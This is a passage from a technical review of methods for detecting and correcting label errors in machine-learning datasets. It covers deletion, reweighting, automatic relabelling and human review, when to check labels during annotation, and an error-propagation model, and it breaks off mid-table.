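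Deleting flagged examples adds no wrong labels, but it loses some correct examples. If one wrong label harms the trained model as much as *w* right ones help it, deletion helps when *P* > 1 / (1 + *w*). Nobody knows *w* exactly, but it is probably well above 1 in a large dataset, where one more correct example adds little. The formula also assumes that all correct examples are equally useful, but those flagged by mistake may be more useful than most. *LEMoN* notes that they can include rare concepts, dialect phrases and images of minority groups, and therefore recommends expert review over unsupervised deletion.

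Giving every flagged example the same reduced weight has the same break-even precision as deletion, because it scales down the benefit and the harm equally. If precision is below break-even, reducing the weight does less harm than deletion. The weight can also vary by example, so that a label that is probably right keeps most of its influence.

Suppose human reviewers fix a share *a* of the flagged errors and wrongly change a share *b* of the flagged labels that were correct. If *P* is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, review reduces the number of errors when *P* > *b* / (*a* + *b*). This threshold is usually low, and the main constraint is the reviewers' time.

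| Action | If the label is wrong | If the label is right | Break-even precision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes an error | Loses a correct example | 1 / (1 + *w*) | 17% if *w* = 5 |
| Reduce the weight | Weakens an error | Weakens a correct example | 1 / (1 + *w*) | 17% if *w* = 5 |
| Relabel automatically | Fixes a share *c* | Creates an error | 1 / (1 + *c*) | 58% if *c* = 0.73 |
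| Review | Fixes a share *a* | Creates an error in a share *b* | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 5% if *a* = 0.90, *b* = 0.05 |

In confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues delete the flagged examples, then give more weight to classes that lost many of them. The weight for class *i* is its estimated true share of the dataset divided by Q[*i*][*i*], the share of examples whose given label and true label are both *i*. In the earlier ten-image example, the weights are 0.525 / 0.400 = 1.31 for "cat" and 0.475 / 0.375 = 1.27 for "dog".

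*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used agreement between two strong classifiers to flag ImageNet labels and found that precision rose with the models' confidence. It can therefore make sense to relabel the most confidently flagged examples automatically and review others.

### Spending a fixed review budget

The detector in the audit example flags 1,000 of 20,000 images. Of these, 500 are real errors, and the detector misses another 380. Suppose that precision decreases down the ranking as shown in the table below, that automatic replacements are right for 70% of the errors in each group, and that reviewers need one minute per image and make no mistakes. The last two columns give the net reduction in wrong labels.

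| Rank of flag | Real errors | Precision | Review all | Relabel all automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 240 | 80% | 240 | 108 |
| 301–600 | 150 | 50% | 150 | −45 |
| 601–1,000 | 110 | 27.5% | 110 | −213 |

Ten hours is enough time to review 600 images. Reviewing the first 600 flagged images fixes 390 errors and lowers the error rate from 4.4% to 2.45%, whereas reviewing 600 random images would fix about 26. Automatically relabelling all 1,000 flagged images would leave 150 more wrong labels than before, even though half of the flagged images are mislabelled.

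With only five hours for review, automatically relabelling the first 300 flagged examples and reviewing the next 300 gives a net reduction of 108 + 150 = 258 errors. This is slightly better than reviewing the first 300, which fixes 240. Reviewers add the most where automatic relabelling would do little good or some harm. However, the combined plan leaves 60 new errors in the dataset, and it loses its advantage if fewer than 62.5% of the replacements are right.

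After ten hours of review, 400 flagged examples remain. Deleting them would remove 110 errors and 290 correct examples, which helps only if a wrong label harms the model at least 2.6 times as much as a correct one helps it.

Reviewers make mistakes. If they fix 90% of the errors they see and wrongly change 5% of the correct labels, reviewing the first 600 flagged images still removes a net 340 errors. At the same rates, reviewing 600 random images would fix 24 labels and make 29 correct labels wrong. Pickler and colleagues also point out that relabelling can introduce new errors.

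In Penquitt and colleagues' study of KITTI pedestrians, more careful review meant that fewer boxes could be checked in the same time. Having 11 people answer whether a box contained a pedestrian took 38 seconds of annotators' time per box in total. Splitting this into two simpler questions, with 11 answers to each, took 57 seconds, and collecting extra answers for doubtful boxes raised the average to 78. Ten hours of annotators' time would therefore cover about 950, 630 or 460 boxes. The fastest option covers about twice as many boxes as the most careful one, but it was the one that introduced several hundred new errors.

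### What deletion does to trained models

Deleting flagged examples removes wrong labels but also makes the training set smaller. To separate the two effects, researchers can delete the same number of randomly chosen examples instead and compare the results.

Northcutt and colleagues tested removal on ImageNet, where confident learning flagged about 10% of the training images. They trained ResNet-18 after removing 20%, 40% and so on up to all of the flagged images. Removing flagged images gave higher accuracy than removing random ones in nearly every experiment and, on average over five runs, slightly higher accuracy than removing nothing. A single run with the larger ResNet-50 showed a similar advantage over random removal.

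The gain was modest. Many of the removed images were probably labelled correctly, since at most 58% of such flags identified real label errors. The validation labels also contain errors, which may hide part of the improvement.

Deletion helps much more when a large share of the labels is wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 20% planted errors, the default variant of confident learning raised accuracy from about 79% to 91%, although a third of the images it deleted had correct labels. With 40% planted errors, accuracy rose from about 60% to 87%. With 70%, no variant got above 42%.

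Li and colleagues removed flagged examples and retrained models in 22 settings where the label errors were planted, made by people or came from the web. Accuracy rose in every setting, by 11.6 points on average and by 28 to 47 points when 60% of the labels were wrong. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. On datasets without planted errors, label-swap deleted at most 1.2% of the examples, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points.

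These gains are probably larger than most projects would get. Li and colleagues trained every model well past its peak accuracy, until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Stopping earlier would have improved the original models without any cleaning.

Their results also suggest that deleting errors more precisely doesn't necessarily make the retrained model more accurate. In the 11 settings where they compared label-swap with confident learning, an average of 93.7% of the examples that label-swap deleted were errors, compared with 84.6% for confident learning, which deleted more examples in total. The retrained models had almost the same average accuracy, 90.2% with label-swap and 90.3% with confident learning.

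### Amazon reviews and image captions

The experiment on Amazon reviews needs some care. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that fewer than 4% of the star ratings were wrong, too few to show much benefit from cleaning. They therefore built a training set of a million reviews from about 244,000 that confident learning had flagged and a random selection of the rest. Then they ran confident learning on this set, deleted what it flagged and trained a simple text classifier. The control was the same classifier trained on all million reviews:

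| Epochs | No deletion | Confident learning, default |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| 20 | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| 50 | 84.4% | 90.1% |

The largest gain, from 84.4% to 90.1%, is partly due to comparison with a classifier that had started to memorise wrong ratings. If training stops at each classifier's best point, the gain is just under four points.

The training set's estimated error rate of 24% is also based on counting every flagged review as an error, but crowd workers confirmed only 51% to 73% of a sample of such flags. Confident learning was well suited to finding the suspicious reviews again because it had chosen them. The test reviews were an ordinary tenth of the dataset, so the improvement is real, but a project with 4% errors should expect a much smaller one.

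*LEMoN* tested deletion on a set of captions, 40% of which had planted errors. The researchers deleted the 40% of examples with the most suspicious scores and fine-tuned a captioning model on the rest. They scored the model's captions from 0 to 100 with BLEU-4, which compares short word sequences in those captions with those in human captions.

| Dataset | No deletion | CLIP distance | LEMoN | Clean captions |
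|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | 27.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 31.0 |
| MS COCO | 35.0 | 37.8 | 38.0 | 37.9 |

Deleting the examples LEMoN flagged gained 1.6 points on Flickr30k and 3.0 on MS COCO, so the paper's headline figure of more than 2 points holds for the average but not for Flickr30k. Deletion recovered about half of the possible improvement on Flickr30k and all of it on MS COCO. Plain CLIP distance did about as well, so LEMoN's neighbour terms made little difference here. The researchers also knew how many examples to delete, because they knew how many errors they had planted.

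Fewer studies test automatic relabelling. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) used it on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. A classifier's accuracy rose from 71.2% with the original noisy labels to 75.5% with the corrected ones, and to just over 73% with labels corrected by two versions of Docta. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) found that correcting the most labels didn't always produce the best classifier, apparently because it also matters which examples are corrected. Its own method usually did best, but other methods sometimes led to better classifiers.

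### When cleaning doesn't help

Deleting too many examples can harm a model more than the label errors do. In another of *LEMoN*'s experiments, the researchers trained a CLIP model on 2.9 million captioned web images and used it to choose the million least suspicious. A new model trained on that million did worse on standard classification tasks than one trained on the full collection.

Deleting flagged examples can also do harm when the data has no errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) studied material measurements extracted from scientific papers. Its model-based detector flagged 4.5% of the records in error-free data, and deleting them raised the average prediction error by about 5%. When 15% of the records had errors, cleaning combined with automatic repair recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Down-weighting, through a training loss that limits the influence of extreme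 values, recovered about half. The study recommends reviewing or down-weighting the records flagged by the model-based detector, partly because only 55% of the records it flagged were actually wrong when 5% of the data had errors.

Deleting the examples that a poor detector flags can be worse than deleting none. *SELECT* compared several ways to delete suspicious transcriptions of photographed words, with random deletion as a control. Most of the other methods lowered the accuracy of text-recognition models trained on the remaining data, while SELECT raised it. SELECT beat one of the other methods by only about 0.3 points when both deleted 24,000 examples.

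*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Its dataset has 870,514 apps labelled "removed" or "stable", depending on whether each app was still in the store at a later date. The researchers wanted to predict which apps break Google's rules, but developers had withdrawn some of the "removed" apps voluntarily, and some of the "stable" apps broke the rules but hadn't been caught yet.

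One detector looked for unusual apps, a second compared each app with its neighbours, and a third flagged apps whose label differed from a classifier's held-out prediction. Deleting flagged apps never improved the removal model, which separates removed apps from stable ones. Its AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.770 without the apps that the classifier had flagged. Deleting only the apps that all three detectors had flagged, or reversing their labels, made almost no difference.

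There are two likely reasons. First, the classifier disagreed with 30% of the labels because removals are hard to predict, so many of the examples it flagged were probably difficult cases rather than label errors. Second, the test labels, like the training labels, recorded whether an app had disappeared, so a model that learned to recognise rule-breaking apps better could get a lower score.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also trained a model on only the apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its AUC was 0.25, far worse than chance, which they interpret as evidence of inconsistent labels. This evidence is weak, because selecting apps that a classifier gets wrong would produce a reversed pattern even if every label were right. Better evidence is that the flagged apps were less than half as common as expected among removals that two malware scanners had confirmed.

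### Cleaning evaluation data

Cleaning a test set can change a model's measured performance without changing the model itself. *AutoVDC* measured this effect with KITTI's test annotations. The researchers used the method to clean the version with 758 planted errors and evaluated the object detector DETR on each version.

| Test annotations | Planted errors deleted | Valid annotations deleted | DETR's average precision | DETR's average recall |
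|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| With planted errors | – | – | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Cleaned by Llama, zero-shot | 344 | 41 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Cleaned by Llama, fine-tuned | 666 | 67 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Cleaned by Llama, fine-tuned to give reasons | 696 | 46 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The best version of the cleaning method completely restored DETR's recall in detecting objects but recovered only about two thirds of its lost precision. This is probably because deleting a misplaced box leaves a real object without an annotation, so the evaluation counts it as a mistake if DETR finds that object. Someone would have to redraw the box to fix this.

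A higher score after cleaning is also poor evidence that the deleted annotations were wrong. AutoVDC only considers annotations that conflict with DETR's predictions, so deleting them tends to raise DETR's score whether or not they are wrong. On KITTI, the planted errors show that most of the deletions were justified, but in a real project people would need to check the deletions.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) found a similar difference between training and evaluation in handwriting recognition. Excluding faulty test examples noticeably lowered the measured error rate on every dataset. Cleaning the training data clearly helped only on Ajami, which had more images that were badly cropped or wrongly rotated.

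Correcting test labels can affect models differently. On RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach first dropped the 4,719 test pages with wrong or uncertain labels. Every model's accuracy rose, by 2.3 to 4.1 points for models trained on the dataset and by 3.1 to 6.8 points for models trained elsewhere, which hadn't learned its label errors. When they then corrected the test labels instead, only the two models with the highest original scores lost accuracy, because those scores had counted predictions that matched wrong labels as correct. Retraining on corrected labels added another 2.2 to 2.8 points.

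It is best to correct the test set before judging whether cleaning the training set worked. Test sets are usually small enough for people to review every flagged example, along with a random sample of unflagged ones.

### Human-Corrected Labels

People can also resolve disagreements between models during labelling. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026), two VLMs, CLIP and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, label each image. If they choose the same class, the method accepts it. If not, a person provides the label.

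The table shows the results on six datasets. For comparison, the last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what the results would be if people labelled the same number of images, chosen at random, and CLIP labelled the rest.

| Dataset | Labelled by people | Accuracy where VLMs agree | Accuracy of all labels | Same human effort, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 93.0% | 96.9% | 89.3% |
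| Tiny ImageNet | 64% | 94.6% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 36% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 92.0% |
| Food-101 | 51% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 74% | 81.8% | 95.2% | 85.0% |
| DTD (textures) | 52% | 81.3% | 91.0% | 77.1% |

Sending people the disagreements is clearly better than sending them random images. But the paper's description of this as minimal human effort is too generous, since people label more than half of the images in five of the six datasets. The accuracy figures also match a calculation that assumes people never make mistakes.

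Li, Chen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features. They used CLIP's probabilities for all the classes, instead of a single label, for images on which the VLMs agreed. Accuracy was within 1.3 points of a classifier trained on the datasets' own labels on every dataset except DTD, where it was 70.8% compared with 76.0%. On EuroSAT, adding the VLM-labelled images to the human-labelled ones barely improved accuracy.

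Adding a third VLM, LLaVA, didn't help. With three models, people labelled an image only if each model gave it a different label, and otherwise it got the majority label. On Caltech-101 this reduced the share of images labelled by people from 36% to 29%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 74.2%, probably because two models often agreed on a wrong label.

A project could also use the same rule to choose which existing labels to review. It would accept a given label if both VLMs chose it independently and send the other examples to a person. Mistakes shared by the annotators and both models would still go unnoticed, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the accepted labels.

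## Choosing when to check labels

A project can check labels while people are still producing them or wait until the dataset is finished. Kothari and colleagues, who work at the data-annotation company Centific, argue in a position paper at ICML 2026 that early checks are more cost-effective for most projects. They distinguish three points for checking labels. T0 comes after a model has produced provisional labels and before people start work, T1 after annotators submit their labels, and T2 after reviewers have accepted or changed them.

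| | T0 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Images, machine labels and the model's confidence | Also the annotators' labels and what they changed | Also the reviewers' decisions |
| Errors that can be present | The model's mistakes | Model mistakes that annotators accepted, and their own | Mistakes that reviewers missed or introduced |
| Human work already spent | None | Annotation | Annotation and review |
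| Confident learning | Needs a classifier trained on other, trusted labels | Can use the project's own labels once there are enough | Same as T1, with fewer errors to find |
| VLM judge | Can run | Can run | Can run |
| Agreement between annotators | Impossible | Needs two independent annotators | Needs two independent annotators |

At T0, a check can look for labels with low confidence, images with suspiciously few boxes, or errors that the model repeats. At T1, it can also compare each annotator's label with the machine's. An unchanged label is hard to interpret because the annotator may have agreed with it or hardly looked at it. At T2, a check can find reviewers who approve nearly everything or repeatedly make the same wrong change.

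### What each detector needs

At T0, the only given labels for confident learning come from a model. A classifier trained on them would learn the model's repeated mistakes, so cross-validation is of little use. The project needs a classifier trained on labels that people have already checked, perhaps from an earlier batch.

During annotation (T1), cross-validation works once annotators have finished enough examples of each class. The resulting classifier can score new labels as they arrive, since it hasn't trained on them. Confident learning can also run after review (T2), but its precision falls because fewer errors remain. Recall probably falls too, since reviewers tend to fix the obvious errors first.

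A VLM judge needs only the image, the label and the labelling rules, so it can run at any stage, even on the first label. At T0, a judge works better if it is a different model from the one that produced the labels. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled images and text, and six models estimated how likely each label was to be wrong. The best judge was usually a model other than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o did nearly as well on most datasets.

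Measuring agreement between annotators requires at least two people to label the same example, which roughly doubles the cost of annotation. They also have to work independently. If both start from the same machine label, they may agree only because neither changed it.

### What a check at T0 can save

Kothari and colleagues overestimate the savings from catching an error at T0, unless software can replace the wrong label. They reason that catching it at T0 saves the whole cost of annotating and reviewing that label, while catching it at T2 saves nothing. But if an annotator has to correct the label, the project still pays for the annotation. Annotators also have to add objects that the model missed, so someone usually looks at every image anyway. False alarms at T0 can increase the cost by causing unnecessary rework, as the position paper acknowledges.

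The savings are larger if labels that pass the check never go to a person. In Lin and colleagues' method, people review only the labels that the judge rates most suspicious, up to a fixed budget. Models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of models trained on fully human labels on most of the datasets, with up to 90% less human work. However, nobody reviews the errors that the judge misses.

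A check at T0 can also help people who still review everything. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 120 people corrected an object detector's boxes on KITTI street scenes. Half of them, chosen at random, saw each box's borders coloured from blue to red according to how unsure the model was of their position. The average IoU with boxes the researchers had redrawn themselves was 86.9% for the model's boxes, 88.3% after correction without colours and 89.0% after correction with them.

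The colours made people's corrections about 50% more effective. They also cut the average time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds, although the evidence for this is weaker. Without colours, people were more likely to adjust boxes that the model was sure of, which were often already good. The experiment only compared labelling with and without colours, so it can't show whether the same information would have helped a reviewer just as much later on.

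Machine errors are more likely to remain at T1 when they are harder for annotators to notice. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted some errors. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions, even though the definitions appeared on every screen.

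There were only ten tables, so each of these rates depends on very few examples. But the result suggests that a T0 check would be most useful for violations of the labelling rules. Unfortunately, these violations are also difficult for automated judges, particularly when the rules are vague.

### The analogy with software defects

The argument for early checks comes mainly from software engineering, where "shift left" means moving tests towards the start of a project. Kothari and colleagues cite estimates that a defect costs 4 to 5 times as much to fix in testing as in design, 10 to 25 times as much once the software is in use, and sometimes up to 100 times as much. They also cite a rule from manufacturing that preventing a fault costs $1, detecting it $10 and correcting it after a failure $100.

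The software figures are less well supported than they look. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the effect to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm or to related work, and often found that the original data were no longer available. Its co-authors include Forrest Shull, whose earlier work is the source of the estimate of 4 to 5 times.

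A study of 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 found that defects didn't consistently take longer to fix when they were fixed later. The median time to fix a design error was 11 minutes in design review and 13 minutes in system testing. For requirements errors, the median rose from 13 to 24 minutes, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The projects were mostly small and all used the same development method. The data also ended before release, so fixing defects after release may still be much more expensive.

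This limitation matters less for the comparison with labelling, because T0, T1 and T2 all come before anyone trains a model on the finished dataset. A defect found after release would correspond to a label error found once the model is in use.

Software defects can also become expensive because other code depends on the faulty part. Most label errors are isolated. If a photograph of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier", the other labels remain correct, and changing this one takes about as long at T2 as at T1. Video is a partial exception because a mistake about which object is which can carry over to later frames.

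Early checks should save the most work when errors are systematic, such as those caused by an unclear labelling rule, the closest parallel to a faulty requirement. A team that discovers after 100 labels that its rules don't distinguish memos from letters can recheck those 100, but the correction can take years if the team discovers this after 400,000 labels, as happened with RVL-CDIP.

Kothari and colleagues accept that the analogy is unproven, and their own cost estimates are much less dramatic. For a project with one annotator per example, they put the relative cost of checking at 1.0 for T0, 1.2 for T1 and 1.3 for T2. They rate the resulting quality "basic" for T0 and "good" for the other two. These figures come from the team's experience with video annotation, not from measurements, but they suggest that T0 is slightly cheaper and less effective. The paper's equations imply that timing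 affects only the cost, not the final error rate, if a detector catches the same share of errors at every stage.

Hardly any research directly addresses when to check labels. Kothari and colleagues surveyed 47 papers on annotation quality from 2022 to 2024. All 47 reported how well their validation methods worked, but only two, both surveys of annotation practice, stated when validation took place. The researchers say the papers came from the conferences CVPR, NeurIPS and ICML, but their breakdown lists 16 of them, including the two that mention timing, under other venues. They also read the public documentation of six annotation platforms and found none that presents the timing of checks as a setting with known advantages and disadvantages.

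The survey shows that researchers rarely report at what stage they check labels, but this is not evidence that timing matters. Some may have left it out because it was obvious. For instance, a method for cleaning a published dataset can only run after the labels are finished.

### Feedback while people are labelling

The closest practical evidence comes from a system that checks work before the annotator submits it, between T0 and T1. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber AI Solutions uses language models to check text annotators' work against written guidelines. A model first splits the guidelines into individual rules. Ordinary code then checks formatting rules, such as the length of a message. A small language model checks simple rules, such as whether the first message contains a greeting, and a larger one judges subjective rules, such as whether the tone is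 professional.

The checks run in parallel and take a median of 2.3 seconds. The larger model, given all the rules in one prompt, took 37 seconds and had almost the same overall F1. It was better at subjective rules, perhaps because judging tone requires more context than a single rule provides.

The researchers tested RE-AD on artificial conversations, each with one planted violation of a set of 20 rules. They varied the violations to imitate annotators of different skill:

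| Violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Simulated intermediate | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Simulated novice | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Formatting rules | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Subjective rules | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Three out of five flags on subjective rules were false alarms, so RE-AD presents its flags as suggestions that annotators can dismiss.

During a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the flags. Malreddy and colleagues count the other 18% as false alarms, which would mean a precision of 82%, well above RE-AD's precision on the benchmark. Real work may contain more of the violations that RE-AD detects reliably, but annotators may also have followed some wrong suggestions because that was easier than disputing them. The share of flags that people fix also doesn't measure how many errors the system missed.

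There was no comparison group, so the 82% isn't evidence that immediate feedback works better than later feedback. Annotators might have fixed as many flags if they had received them at the end of the day. Testing this would require randomly assigning annotators to immediate or delayed flags from the same system, then comparing final error rates and total time. Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that practice, interface changes and shifts in the difficulty of the work may also have affected the result. They don't report how many errors the final audit found with and without RE-AD.

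A controlled study with images gives better evidence that immediate feedback helps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LabelAId*, asked 34 people to mark features such as curb ramps and obstacles in street photographs, to map how accessible the pavements are for people with disabilities. For half of the participants, a model showed a warning as soon as they placed a label that was probably wrong. The model made its prediction from information such as the distance to the nearest junction and whether the person had zoomed in. Two researchers later checked every label:

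| Labels | Correct without warnings | Correct with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Curb ramps | 436 of 923 (47%) | 454 of 477 (95%) |
| Other four types | 911 of 1,168 (78%) | 864 of 1,006 (86%) |
| All | 1,347 of 2,091 (64%) | 1,318 of 1,483 (89%) |

People who saw warnings placed almost as many correct labels as people who didn't, and far fewer wrong ones. Curb ramps account for 80% of the difference in wrong labels. One participant had been marking driveways as curb ramps until they learned from an example screen that this was wrong, and others probably made the same mistake.

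The group with warnings placed 579 fewer wrong labels, but the model issued only 172 warnings, so most of the improvement can't have come from people deleting flagged labels. They presumably learned the rule from the first few warnings. Some may also have been more careful, since eight of the 17 said they felt that an AI was watching them. Fewer than 40% of the warnings about obstacles and damaged surfaces were right, but people rejected most of them.

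This effect could make even a mediocre detector useful during labelling. Suppose an annotator labels 50 driveways a day as curb ramps, and a detector independently catches half of these errors. On average, the first warning comes at the second driveway, and an annotator who understands it will stop making the mistake. A check at the end of a five-day batch would find only about 125 of the 250 errors. The advantage disappears if the detector makes the same mistake as the annotator, or if the annotator has learned to ignore its warnings.

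Li, Zhang and colleagues compared immediate warnings with no warnings, so their study doesn't measure the effect of a delay either. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) compared annotation during a customer-support conversation with annotation after it had ended, in about 2,000 cases. Annotating during the conversation raised agreement from 63.9% to 76.5% on whether the system was missing knowledge, but made little difference to the other three judgements. This may be because annotators soon forget some details. However, the study varied when annotators made their judgements, so it doesn't show when someone should check a finished label.

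Feedback can also come too early, because annotators who see a model's answer before forming their own may simply adopt it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text annotation, therefore revealed the model's labels only after people had chosen their own. The model then found some examples that they had overlooked. *LabelAId* also gives feedback only after a person places a label, which may be one reason participants felt free to reject its bad suggestions.

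### Better instructions or another review

Clearer instructions can prevent errors before T0. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) compared clearer instructions with an added review in *Quality Assured*, using 57,648 annotated images from 924 annotators. The annotators, who worked for four annotation companies or through the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, outlined surgical instruments in frames from operation videos. At the companies, 34 experienced workers reviewed the annotations and corrected them where they saw fit.

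The researchers wrote three sets of instructions. The shortest had 168 words of text, the next had 446 words with more examples and rare cases, and the longest had 961 words and pictures. Each annotator used only one set. The table gives the share of images with a severe error, meaning that the annotator had missed an instrument or marked something that wasn't one:

| Company | Short text | Short text, reviewed | Longer text | Longer text, reviewed | With pictures | With pictures, reviewed |
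|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 28% | 19% | 13% | 14% | 11% |
| 3 | 21% | 19% | 25% | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| 4 | 18% | 17% | 12% | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 19% | 16% | 12% | 11% |

When annotators had the short text instructions, reviewing every image made no difference on average, and it made the labels worse at one company. The longest instructions reduced severe errors from 20% to 12% without any review. The longer text instructions without pictures hardly helped annotators at three of the four companies.

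Internal review removed about a third of the severe errors at companies 2 and 3 when the reviewers had the longer text instructions, so Rädsch and colleagues' conclusion that it brings marginal improvements at best is a little too strong. Reviewers used the same instructions as the annotators, and may have needed the extra detail to recognise mistakes. Review was more likely to improve the labels on difficult images, such as those with underexposed or overlapping instruments, so it may make sense to review those images and skip many of the others.

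The study has some limitations. The companies received the instructions from shortest to longest, at least ten days apart, so they may have become better at organising the task, even though different people did the labelling each time. All the images also came from one surgical dataset, where pictures of unfamiliar instruments may be unusually helpful.

Kothari and colleagues respond that the study concerns whether to add a check, not when to run it. This is correct, since all the reviews took place at the same stage. But it also means that a project with money for either an earlier check or better instructions should probably improve the instructions first. In a survey of 298 professional annotators for *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), respondents named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work.

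Early checks can help people write those instructions. If a detector repeatedly flags the same kind of label in the first few hundred examples, someone can review those cases and clarify the rule before most of the labelling begins. Annotators' comments can help too. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project that used comments from its internal annotators to improve the guidelines and video tutorials for external ones, who had no direct contact with the researchers.

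## Comparing a better detector with an earlier check

A project can reduce label errors by improving its detector or by running the same detector at a different stage. Kothari and colleagues give a simple model for comparing the two options. They wrote it to show when timing matters, but it also shows how much the result depends on the detector.

### The error-propagation model

Let *e*₀ be the share of machine labels that are wrong. Annotators notice and correct a share *d*_ann of these errors, and reviewers correct a share *d*_rev of the ones that remain. Without a detector, the final error rate is

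*e*₀ × (1 − *d*_ann) × (1 − *d*_rev)

In the paper's example, 15% of the machine labels are wrong. The example doesn't give the share of errors that annotators and reviewers catch. If annotators catch 60% of the errors and reviewers catch 50% of the rest, the final error rate is 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3%.

A detector that catches a share *d* of the errors multiplies this result by (1 − *d*). Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the detector can run after machine pre-labelling (T0), after annotation (T1) or after review (T2) with the same result. For 10,000 labels and a detector that catches half of the errors, the counts are:

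| | No detector | Detector at T0 | Detector at T1 | Detector at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine labels | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Detector catches | – | 750 | 300 | 150 |
| Annotators catch | 900 | 450 | 900 | 900 |
| Reviewers catch | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Errors left | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The detector catches 750 errors at T0, five times as many as at T2, but people would have corrected 600 of them anyway. The number of errors a check catches is therefore a poor measure of its value.

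A detector that catches 80% of the errors leaves 0.6% of the labels wrong instead of 1.5%, again no matter which stage it runs at. The weaker detector could match this at another stage only if it caught 80% of the errors there. As Kothari and colleagues point out, timing changes quality in this model only if detection rates differ between stages. Their abstract is less careful and describes timing as fundamentally determining error rates.

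The assumed rates at which people catch errors may be too high. In the surgical-image study by Rädsch and colleagues, the vast majority of severe errors remained after review. If reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, 5.4% of the labels remain wrong without a detector and 2.7% with the 50% detector. A lower catch rate doesn't affect the comparison between detectors, because the 80% detector still leaves two fifths as many errors as the 50% one.

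### When annotators add errors

In the model, every error comes from the machine, but people also make mistakes. One figure that Beck and colleagues showed participants was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of reporting emissions, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

The model is easy to extend, although the paper doesn't do so. If annotators add errors to a share *a* of the labels, a detector at T0 can't catch them because they don't exist yet:

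final error rate with a check at T0 = (*e*₀ × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *d*_ann) + *a*) × (1 − *d*_rev)

final error rate with a check at T1 = (*e*₀ × (1 − *d*_ann) + *a*) × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *d*_rev)

With *a* = 2% and the other rates as before, these are the final error rates:

| Detector | T0 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Catches 50% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Catches 80% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

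Here the later check leaves fewer errors. Even a perfect detector would leave 1.0% at T0, because reviewers miss half of the errors that annotators add. If reviewers also introduced errors in 1% of the labels, the 50% detector would leave 3.5% at T0, 3.0% at T1 and 2.5% at T2.

Timing also matters more for the better detector. Moving the 50% detector from T0 to T1 reduces the remaining errors by a fifth, while moving the 80% detector reduces them by half. But the better detector at T0 still leaves fewer errors than the weaker one at T1.

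An early check could have an advantage if machine errors are easier to detect than human ones. Kothari and colleagues suggest they may be, because a model's mistakes are more systematic. In this example, a detector would have to catch more than 67% of the errors at T0 to do better than one that catches 50% at T1.

### When the detector and people miss the same errors

The model also treats each check as independent of the others. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, examined this assumption for software that helps doctors find cancer in breast X-rays. If the software and the doctor each search an image separately, the probability that both miss a cancer is

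P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(doctor misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two tend to miss the same cases. If it is positive, they miss more cancers together than they would if their misses were independent.

The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose that half of the machine's errors are easy to notice and half are hard, and compare two detectors that each catch half of all errors:

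| Share of errors caught | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Reviewers | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Detector A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Detector B | 10% | 90% | 50% |

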